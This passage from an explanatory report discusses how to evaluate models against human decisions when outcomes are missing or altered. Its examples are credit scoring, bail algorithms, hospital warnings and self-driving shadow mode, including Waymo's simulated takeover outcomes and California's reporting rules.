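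One suggestion is to treat the human decision as correct wherever people are almost certain to reject a case. Researchers tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn whether a child later enters care only if they investigate the call. The change made little difference to the model's measured accuracy, probably because staff were rarely so consistent about which calls to dismiss.

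The suggestion makes sense for training a model when the experts are reliable. It is a poor way to test for divergence because it assumes the humans are right in cases nobody has checked. If the bank's officers have always turned away seasonal workers and a model approves them, the test would count each approval as an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people may be consistent because they share a misconception.

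### Setting bounds

A bank can calculate how the result changes over a plausible range of default rates for declined applicants, instead of guessing a single rate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) developed a way to do this. The bank chooses a limit on how much riskier declined applicants could be than borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. A limit of 1 means the two groups are equally risky, and a limit of 2 means declined applicants could be up to twice as likely to default.

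The researchers applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third of these became loans, because the bank declined some applicants and others declined the bank's offer. The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans. Its AUROC was 0.637 under the assumption that unfunded applicants were no riskier than similar borrowers. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The score is better than guessing under either assumption, but the bank can't tell from these data whether it is barely useful or fairly good.

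A bank can also calculate how wrong its assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The Australian score had larger errors for applicants with below-average incomes, and Rambachan and colleagues calculated that this gap would persist unless unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. In the loan example, suppose officers approved some applicants with files much like those of the 600, and 8% of those approved applicants defaulted. The 600 would have to be about 2.3 times as likely to default before the model's default rate exceeded the officers'. The bank's managers can then discuss whether the officers could have known enough to spot such a large difference.

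Outside evidence can help them choose a limit. Some of the 600 will have credit cards or loans from other lenders, and a credit bureau may have records of whether they repaid those. This evidence is useful only if repaying another debt predicts repaying this one about equally well for approved and declined applicants. That may not hold if, for instance, declined applicants had to accept much harsher terms elsewhere.

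### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, it can use differences in their strictness to learn some of the missing outcomes without making new loans. In the earlier example, lenient officers approve 84% of applicants and strict officers approve 56%, but both rank applicants as the model does. Each group of officers receives 5,000 applications, of which the model approves 3,400. The lenient officers approve all 3,400 of theirs, while the strict officers approve only 2,800, leaving 600 with no outcome.

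Because the assignment was random, the two groups of 3,400 should contain about the same number of people who would default. If 154 of the lenient officers' 3,400 and 94 of the strict officers' 2,800 default, for the total of 248 in the table, then about 60 of the missing 600 would have defaulted. That is 10%, the same as in the random trial.

Few officers approve everyone the model approves, so the bank may need to estimate the default rate at full approval by extending the trend across officers. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) describes this as estimating what a "supremely lenient" judge would see. Suppose officers who approve 80% of the model's choices have a default rate of 3.3% on those loans, and officers who approve 90% have a rate of 3.9%. A straight line through these points gives 4.5% at 100%. The estimate could be badly wrong if the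 last 10% of applicants are much riskier than the trend suggests. It could also be wrong if lenient officers help their borrowers more after making the loan.

#### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to compare the judges with an algorithm. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained the algorithm on the current charge, criminal record and age, and tested it on defendants who were not in the training data.

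The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would fail to appear. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. The judges might have misjudged the risk, or recognised it and accepted it.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, depending mostly on who was working that day, so the judges heard similar cases. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did and differed only in their thresholds, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge released. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have made all of these extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third came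 from that group, and the rest were people with lower predicted risk.

The table compares what stricter judges achieved with what they could have achieved by following the algorithm's ranking, in both cases relative to the most lenient fifth:

| | Increase in jailing rate | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual decisions | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm's ranking, same reduction | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
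| Algorithm's ranking, same jailing rate | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

This comparison is convincing because it involves only jailing people whom lenient judges had released, so the researchers knew what those people did. Replacing the judges' decisions entirely would also mean releasing people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes for these people from released defendants with similar records. They calculated that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by 41.8% without increasing failures to appear. Both figures rely on the same kind of assumption as reject inference, but the researchers report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges could see and the data did not include.

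"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" also tested whether judges benefited from information missing from the recorded data. It trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from that data, then simulated releasing defendants in the order in which the model expected judges to release them. This model did better than the judges. Unrecorded influences, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, therefore seem on average to have made the judges' decisions worse. A bank should likewise not assume that a loan officer who departs from what the file suggests has good private information.

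#### Whether the judges had other aims

The algorithm's advantage would mean less if judges had knowingly accepted more missed court dates in exchange for something else they valued. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether judges wanted to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants, or cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. They found that an algorithmic ranking could reduce both failures to appear and the racial disparities in jailing. The algorithm also reduced every category of crime, even though it had learned only to predict failures to appear. When the researchers trained it to predict serious violence instead, it could reduce murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without more detentions.

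These results make it hard to explain the judges' decisions by either of those aims. They do not rule out aims that the researchers did not measure, and even the result on race depends on how fairness is defined. Arnold and colleagues also studied a bail algorithm for New York City that did not use race as an input. It recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because an algorithm can treat Black defendants better than judges do and still treat them worse than equally risky white defendants.

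Bail is also an unusually easy case, because the law gives judges one narrow task. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against drawing similar conclusions about sentencing, because judges there also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, and data on these are missing. A model could predict reoffending better than a judge and still recommend worse sentences. Similarly, if the bank has a public duty to serve a poor region, the officers' 120 extra defaults might be an acceptable result of meeting that duty. The bank would need to decide how much such lending is worth, then check whether the 800 borrowers actually come from that region.

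### Whether overrides improve decisions

Lenders that already use a model face selective labels whenever staff override it. When an officer approves someone the model would decline, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but it gets no such evidence when an officer declines someone the model would approve. A review of outcomes will therefore reveal officers who are too generous but not those who are too cautious.

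Even the outcomes the bank can see are easy to misread. The 800 borrowers whom only the officers approved defaulted at a rate of 15%, so with the gains and losses in this example, the bank lost an average of $500 on each. But the officers chose these 800 from the 3,200 applicants the model declined. If a random 800 of those 3,200 would have defaulted at 25%, the officers were good at picking the safer applicants but picked too many. The bank should then tighten the officers' threshold and keep using their judgement.

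*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates judges' ability to recognise risk from their leniency. It studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation on each defendant and often overrode it. The researchers compared the pretrial misconduct rate of each judge's defendants, which included missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Because the release rates match, a judge's leniency doesn't affect the comparison, and a judge who recognises risk better than the algorithm has a lower misconduct rate. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and whose outcomes therefore couldn't be observed, so the researchers estimated those outcomes from how misconduct rates varied between strict and lenient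 judges.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The results were similar under different definitions of misconduct and within groups of defendants split by race, age or education level, which makes it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other aim.

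The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a count of overrides would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

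A bank could do the same by comparing each officer with the model at that officer's own approval rate. It would need many files per officer, since an officer with 5 defaults in 100 approvals could easily have had 2 or 9 defaults by chance. The results for judges may not carry over to lending. *Rise of the Machines* cites a 2020 study by Costello and colleagues in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's lending recommendations. Commercial loans may leave more room for useful judgement than consumer loans. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) studied a large US bank that used an algorithmic scorecard for commercial loans but still gave its managers discretion over the ratings.

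### When treatment prevents the predicted harm

Hospitals also learn some outcomes only when a doctor decides to test for them. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only an echocardiogram, a more expensive ultrasound scan, can confirm the disease, so a model's developers know whether it was right only for patients whose doctors ordered one. The share of warnings that are correct among those patients may not apply to everyone else, because the disease is not equally common in the two groups. Suppose the model detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 20% of patients have the disease, two-thirds of its warnings are correct, but if only 5% have it, fewer than a third are. A hospital can check by scanning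 a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have referred, which is much easier to justify than lending money to people who may default.

A harder problem arises when the outcome is available but the doctor has changed it. Suppose a model in a silent trial flags 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors recognise the danger in 80 of them and treat them, reducing their risk to 10%. Eight of the 80 treated patients deteriorate, as do eight of the 20 untreated patients. The log contains 16 warnings that came true and 84 apparent false alarms. Without treatment, 40 warnings would have come true, so the treatment made 24 correct warnings look false.

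The model looks worse when the doctors are better at preventing deterioration. If they had treated all 100 patients, only 10 would have deteriorated, and a reviewer might conclude that the model exaggerates risk or gives too much weight to missed cases. The model would seem misaligned because the doctors agreed with it and acted. Retraining the model on these records could teach it that such patients are at low risk. If the hospital then used the new estimates to decide whom to treat, it might withhold the treatment that had kept these patients safe.

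The same thing can happen outside medicine. Bushway and Smith, cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, argue that if judges send young offenders to a programme that greatly reduces their risk, the data may show no link between youth and risk. In lending, an officer who is worried about an applicant may approve a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor. If the borrower repays, the model's high risk estimate looks wrong, even though it was for the original loan. The bank should therefore record both the requested and the approved terms, and count approvals with changed terms separately from plain approvals.

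Hospitals can begin by recording when each treatment started, so that reviewers can tell which outcomes it might have changed. Doctors usually treat the sicker patients, so comparing treated with untreated patients is not enough. Reviewers can learn more by comparing patients whose treatment differed for reasons unrelated to their health. Rambachan and colleagues mention the shift or day of the week on which patients arrive as one possible source of such differences. This works only if similar patients arrive at each time and the time of arrival affects their health only through the treatment.

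The hospital can also test the model against something that happens before treatment can take effect. Joshi and colleagues suggest that silent trials measure an early outcome closely related to the one that matters. For a model that predicts deterioration, this could be a drop in blood pressure before the first dose of a drug. The hospital can also ask experts whether each patient needed the treatment, instead of counting only those who got worse. It usually cannot copy the bank's random trial, because that would mean leaving some patients untreated when their doctors believe they are in danger.

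## Comparing sequences of actions, with evidence from driving

Reviewers can usually judge each loan decision separately, because approving one loan does not change the next application in the queue. But when someone is driving, each turn of the wheel changes what they see a moment later, and one mistake can lead to another.

When a driving system runs in shadow mode, a person steers the car, so the system observes the road only from where that person has driven. This is a form of open-loop testing, in which the model's actions do not affect the situations it encounters next. In closed-loop testing, the model controls a real or simulated car, so its actions do affect those situations.

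Suppose a system would point the car 1 degree too far to the left. At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), the car would move sideways 26 centimetres per second. If the lane marking were 80 centimetres away, the car would cross it in about three seconds unless the system corrected its course. But in the shadow run, a person keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the system makes each decision from a good position and the log records a 1-degree error that never grows. The log does not show whether the system would have noticed the drift and steered back.

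### How small errors accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about models that learn by copying an expert. If a model makes errors on a share *ε* of steps while the expert is in control, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* errors on average when it takes control for *T* steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, a shadow run would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 errors, but the model in control could average as many as 100² × 0.001 = 10.

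The figure of 10 describes an extreme case. The 0.1% is an average over all the steps, so a model could have a 10% chance of an error at the first step, such as pulling out of a junction, and no errors at the other 99 while a person drives. If an error at the junction put the car in a position where the model got every later step wrong too, it would make 100 errors 10% of the time, or 10 on average. Other assumptions lead to smaller totals:

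| What happens after an error | Expected errors over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A person keeps the car on course, as in shadow mode | 0.1 |
| The model is back on course after three wrong steps | About 0.3 |
| The model never recovers, and the first error is equally likely at any step | About 5 |
| The model never recovers, and every first error comes at step one | 10 |

Most driving is closer to the second row than the last, because a car that drifts a little can usually drift back. Ross and colleagues show that errors grow only in proportion to the number of steps if an expert could quickly recover from the model's mistakes and the model's error rate stays low in the situations its own driving creates. A shadow run does not measure that error rate, because human drivers rarely let the car slide towards the kerb, so the log rarely shows what the model would do there.

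Their solution, DAgger, is close to a shadow run with the roles reversed. The model acts, the expert states what they would have done in each situation the model reaches, and the model trains on those answers. Letting the model act is safe in a racing game, one of the settings where the researchers tested DAgger, but on a public road someone has to be ready to take over.

The bank would have the same problem if its model made a series of decisions about each customer. Suppose the model sets a credit limit every month and matches the officer's choice 86% of the time, as it does on loan applications. If the monthly matches are independent, the model will match the officer for a whole year on only 16% of accounts. On the other 84%, the model's choices would have led to a different borrowing history, but the log contains only its responses to the history that the officer's choices produced. Replaying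 old conversations through a language model has the same limitation.

### Early comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop scores

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving models and tested them open-loop and closed-loop in CARLA, a driving simulator. For the open-loop score, they measured how much each model's steering differed from an automated expert's. For the closed-loop score, they let each model steer through an unfamiliar town and counted the trips it completed.

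Among the half of the models with the smallest steering errors, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Leaving out the worst models tends to weaken a correlation, but a company choosing a model would leave them out too.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test data included moments when the researchers had deliberately disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when it included images from two cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera shows roughly what the model would see if the car were heading the wrong way, so these images help test whether the model would steer back. A team running a shadow test could get some of this benefit by separately scoring the moments when the human driver was correcting a swerve or returning to the lane.

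Changing the error measure also helped. The correlation of 0.39 was for average squared error, while average absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. When Codevilla and colleagues used squared error to pick the best driver from a group of models, they picked correctly in 6 of 12 cases. With a measure of each error relative to the sharpness of the turn, they picked correctly in 10.

Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The researchers found no obvious difference between their steering predictions, except that the model that crashed made one large error during a turn. A one-second mistake can cause a crash but barely changes an average over hours of driving.

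Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of score could even move in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, to test planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop scores measure how well the planner drives for 15 seconds, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. In one closed-loop version the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the other they react. All scores run from 0 to 100:

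| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others repeat | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested, although it received only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. IDM is a simple rule, more than twenty years old, for following the car ahead at a safe distance. It agreed poorly with human drivers but drove much better than PDM-Open. In one example, IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road. A shadow log would record that as a divergence lasting several seconds, even if both lanes were acceptable.

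PDM-Closed simulates 15 variations on IDM's plan and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid is the same planner with a learned correction to the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The correction doubled the planner's score for agreement with humans, from 42 to 84, but had no effect on the driving, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of the plan.

The closed-loop scores also have faults. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reactive simulated cars also follow a version of IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. IDM still scored 76 when the other cars only repeated their recorded movements. The human drivers' own recorded paths scored 80 when the other cars reacted, 12 points below PDM-Closed. This is probably because a recorded path can't adjust when traffic behaves differently than it did in the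 recording, so the gap does not mean that PDM-Closed drives better than people.

### Partly simulated and closed-loop tests

Some newer tests check whether a planned path is safe instead of how closely it matches a human's. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the first version of one such test, NAVSIM. The planner makes a single plan from recorded footage, and the simulator follows that plan for a few seconds while other traffic does not react. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. The test is still open-loop, because the planner never receives the results of its plan.

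*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared both kinds of measure with closed-loop driving in CARLA. Distance from the human's path did not correlate with driving quality across seven methods. NAVSIM's score correlated strongly and positively with it across eight methods, although it misranked some of them because of the trade-off between safety and progress. Eight methods are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a team with a shadow log should measure how far the system's intended path was from the driver's at each divergence and also simulate the intended path to check for collisions.

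The second version of NAVSIM, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), also gives the planner artificial images of the road from positions it might have reached, so the test can include some of the effects of its earlier mistakes. This requires less computing than a full simulation but covers only a short sequence.

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA and has 220 routes, each with one difficult situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes it as the default closed-loop benchmark for systems that learn the whole driving task. The paper describes closed-loop tests as a more faithful measure of driving but notes that, for safety, they are run only in simulation. The comfort score's limits on braking and turning come from recordings of expert drivers at ten readings a second, and the paper points out that earlier work had not checked whether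 these limits still measure comfort in a closed-loop test.

Good open-loop results do not guarantee good driving. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that planners with strong open-loop scores collided when other road users were involved. It focuses on planners that stall, move towards a predicted conflict or brake abruptly. Stalling is especially hard to find in shadow mode. If the system would stop at a junction and never restart, the log may contain only a brief disagreement, because the person drives on and the system gets a new scene.

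Simulators are also least reliable in the situations where a test would be most useful. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), simulators that rebuild scenes from recorded footage can look realistic but struggle with scenes unlike the recordings. NVIDIA's alternative generates new footage in response to the car's actions. *ReSim* reports that generative simulators trained on real driving struggle to show what would follow a dangerous action, because they learn from mostly safe, expert behaviour. *ReSim* therefore adds examples of bad driving from the CARLA simulator to the training data. Without such examples, a simulator could make a misaligned system look safer than it is by failing to show the consequences of the system's worst decisions.

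A company therefore can't yet rely on recorded driving alone. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a better measure for recorded data, but says it is unclear whether current tests that use such data adequately reflect how a system drives on the road.

### Tesla's shadow mode

In September 2016, Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that the company's driver-assistance system would start using radar as a main sensor, without needing a camera to confirm what the radar detected. Radar is prone to false alarms. Fortune (2016) reported Tesla's example of a soda can, whose bottom may look like a large, dangerous object. A bridge or overhead sign can also look like an obstacle if the road rises towards it.

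CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reports how Tesla planned to limit false braking. At first, the cars would only note the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car's computer would "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action" and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects at known locations. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake mildly on the radar signal alone.

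In October, *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'* (2016) reported a broader plan to run Tesla's new self-driving software in the background and collect statistics on false positives and false negatives, to show customers and regulators that the software was safe. For braking, a false positive means the software would have braked unnecessarily, and a false negative means it would have failed to brake when it should have. To count these errors by comparing the software's decisions with the driver's, Tesla has to assume that the driver was right.

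For a bridge, this is a good assumption. The car drove under it, so the bridge was not in the way. The driver's judgement hardly matters, because the safe passage is itself an outcome. But passing an object without braking does not always show that braking was wrong:

- A driver may steer around an object instead of slowing down.
- A driver may be looking at a phone and be lucky.
- The place may change. Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* notes that the scheme assumes the roads stay the same, and a lorry could break down under a bridge on the list.
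- The driver may not have been driving. Tesla counted safe passes with Autopilot on as well as off, and when it was on, the absence of braking was partly the system's own decision.

Several safe passes are also weak evidence about rare dangers. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at a certain kerb steps into the road once in every 1,000 times a car passes. If ten cars pass without braking, there is a 99% chance that all ten pass safely, but a careful driver might still want to slow down there. Tesla's list was for stationary objects, so it would not have covered the pedestrian. However, anyone who uses drivers as the standard for braking in general would record the software's braking there as a false alarm.

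A system trained or tuned on such comparisons would tend to copy ordinary drivers' trade-off between speed and safety. Tesla, its customers and the regulators may want more cautious driving. If so, the software that agreed most closely with drivers would be misaligned with its principals, even though it would have a very low false-positive rate.

### What disengagement reports record

From 2014 until the rules changed in 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations, a report gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software, a test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous driving. It also gave each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

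It is important to record who ended autonomous driving, because a disengagement can itself create danger. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car. Small rounding errors made the driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A shutdown like this one is a system failure, whereas a test driver who takes over from a working system disagrees with it.

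The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, says disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Journalists and investors often want to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the reports leave out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company's most developed service may not appear.

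Even complete reports would mislead if companies drove on different roads. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs one takeover per 10,000 miles on motorways and one per 1,000 miles in cities:

| | Motorway miles | City miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 91 | 1,099 |

Company A looks almost five times better, although the software is the same. Test drivers also affect the rate. If Company A tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt, and they take over five times as often, it will have 95 takeovers and rank slightly below Company B, even though the added caution makes its testing safer. A company's rate can also improve from year to year just because its drivers have learned to trust the car.

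### The reporting rules in late 2026

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended the disengagement reports. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must send instead. Monthly reports began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

| Report | Which cars it covers | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | All | Five-day, update and monthly reports |
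| Hard braking | Cars in testing | Monthly |
| System failures | Cars with a test driver, and deployed cars that need a person ready to take over | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
| Miles driven | All | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
| Police notices of traffic violations | All | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as a priority |

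A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. According to the California State Assembly, the company must give the location, the reduction in speed and the type of object the software reacted to. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue unless a person drives or retrieves it.

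The new reports leave out takeovers from a car that has not malfunctioned, but the reports on hard braking can show something about the software's trade-offs. In 2023 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and other vehicles ran into them. The agency closed the case in 2024 after Cruise changed its software. Someone still has to review the events, because braking hard is correct for a child but usually not for a plastic bag.

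### Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

A company with full sensor recordings can also estimate which takeovers prevented a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports such estimates for the robotaxi company Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The data cover 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles driven between January 2019 and September 2020 with nobody in that seat.

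For each takeover, Waymo followed these steps:

1. It gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. It used the version that had been running in the car, because newer software had already benefited from lessons learned from these events.
2. It simulated where the software would have driven over the next few seconds.
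3. It checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
4. If so, it replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a simulated human reaction, such as braking or swerving, and checked again for contact.
5. If there was still contact, it estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The fourth step prevents some false alarms. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, so the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, seems to drive into it. If the simulation let the driver behind react, that driver would probably brake, and the takeover would not count as having prevented a collision.

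Waymo found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers. It reported 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were also real collisions after a takeover, but Waymo counted them as simulated because the simulated outcome was worse. If the 29 make up less than 0.1% of takeovers, there were more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles or so. Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would therefore have exaggerated the number of prevented collisions about a thousandfold.

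| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reverses into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The real collisions alone suggest that the main problem was other vehicles hitting Waymo's cars from behind. The simulations add many collisions at junctions and during lane changes, nearly all of which the operators had prevented. Because the operators took over, the driving records don't show these outcomes, much as a lender's records don't show whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

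Some of the other takeovers may also have been necessary, because without them the car might have missed a cyclist by a few centimetres or run a red light on an empty road. Waymo also looks for near misses when it analyses takeovers, though its published count covers only contacts. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a finer scale for its simulated events, based on the shortest time to a collision. Up to half a second is a near-crash, up to one second is high risk, and up to two seconds is a lesser risk. A company could sort its takeovers in the same way and have experts review those near the boundaries.

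### Assumptions about other road users

The result of a simulation can depend on a fraction of a second in another driver's reaction time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 18 metres apart, when the front car brakes to a stop. The driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, and covers 15 metres for every second of that delay. With a delay of 1 second, the rear car stops 3 metres short of the front car. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, it would need a gap of 21 metres, so it hits the front car. A human takeover would therefore look necessary only if the simulation assumed the longer delay.

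For its published results, Waymo used models that give a single reaction to each situation, based on data from real collisions and near-collisions. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that a distracted driver could have turned some of the near misses into collisions. They suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead. For the two cars above, an analyst could run the simulation with a hundred realistic reaction times and report that the rear car hits the front one in, say, 30 of them.

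In the simulation of the head-on event, Waymo's car stopped in its lane and a car travelling the wrong way late at night hit it at 29 mph. This result depended on Waymo's assumption that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have tried to avoid the collision. That seems reasonable, but a more alert driver might have avoided contact. The 2025 study of crash-derived scenarios assumes more simply that the other vehicle stays on a preset path whatever the self-driving car does. This will exaggerate the danger when the other driver would have had time to react.

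Waymo's simulations also stopped at the first impact. This covers most of the risk, because in police records for similar roads, 99% of collisions between vehicles had no later impact that was more severe. But a system's response to a collision can matter a great deal. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped after hitting the pedestrian, then moved again and dragged them 20 feet. A simulation that ended at first contact would have missed the decision to move again, and in a shadow run, a human driver would probably have kept the car stopped.

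Even a perfect simulation would not explain why the software would have crashed. Schwall and colleagues point out that other road users broke a rule or drove badly in nearly all of the 47 events, including the eight most severe. That matters more for assigning blame than for assessing alignment. In four of the simulated collisions, Waymo's car was slowing to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, whereas the software would have turned into the other car's path. The software may not have predicted what the other driver would do, or it may have given too little weight to yielding when it had the right of way, and the count of contacts can't distinguish between these explanations.

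### Evidence from driverless cars

When nobody in the car can take over, there is less need to guess what would have happened without a takeover. The software's mistakes have real consequences, so driverless miles provide closed-loop evidence from real roads. Waymo's 2020 data included only 65,000 driverless miles, with one collision, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. Even the full 6.1 million miles in the data were too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes, and most were driven with software from 2019.

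Waymo has driven much further since then. According to a California State Assembly document, its cars covered 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. The same document reports 218 injury crashes and two deaths involving self-driving cars across the US since 2021. These crash and death counts combine all companies and lack matching mileage, so they can't give a crash rate for Waymo.

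Driverless operation has also exposed a problem that shadow mode would be unlikely to reveal. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. The cars eventually completed their trips, and Waymo later updated the software to handle dark signals better. In a shadow run, each car would have logged a decision to stop while its human driver carried on through the junction. A reviewer might have considered stopping reasonable in any single case, and the log would not have shown that many cars running the same software could block a street by stopping at once.

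## Telling a difference in values from an error

When a loan model approves an applicant whom the officer declined, reviewers see two decisions, each of which could result from many combinations of risk estimate and approval threshold. Watching the model decide more applications may not help, because a model that estimates every risk at half its true level can make the same decisions as one that estimates the risks correctly but has a threshold twice as high. The bank therefore needs evidence beyond the decisions.

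### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this problem in its most general form. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner". The reward function scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation tries to work out both the reward function and the planner.

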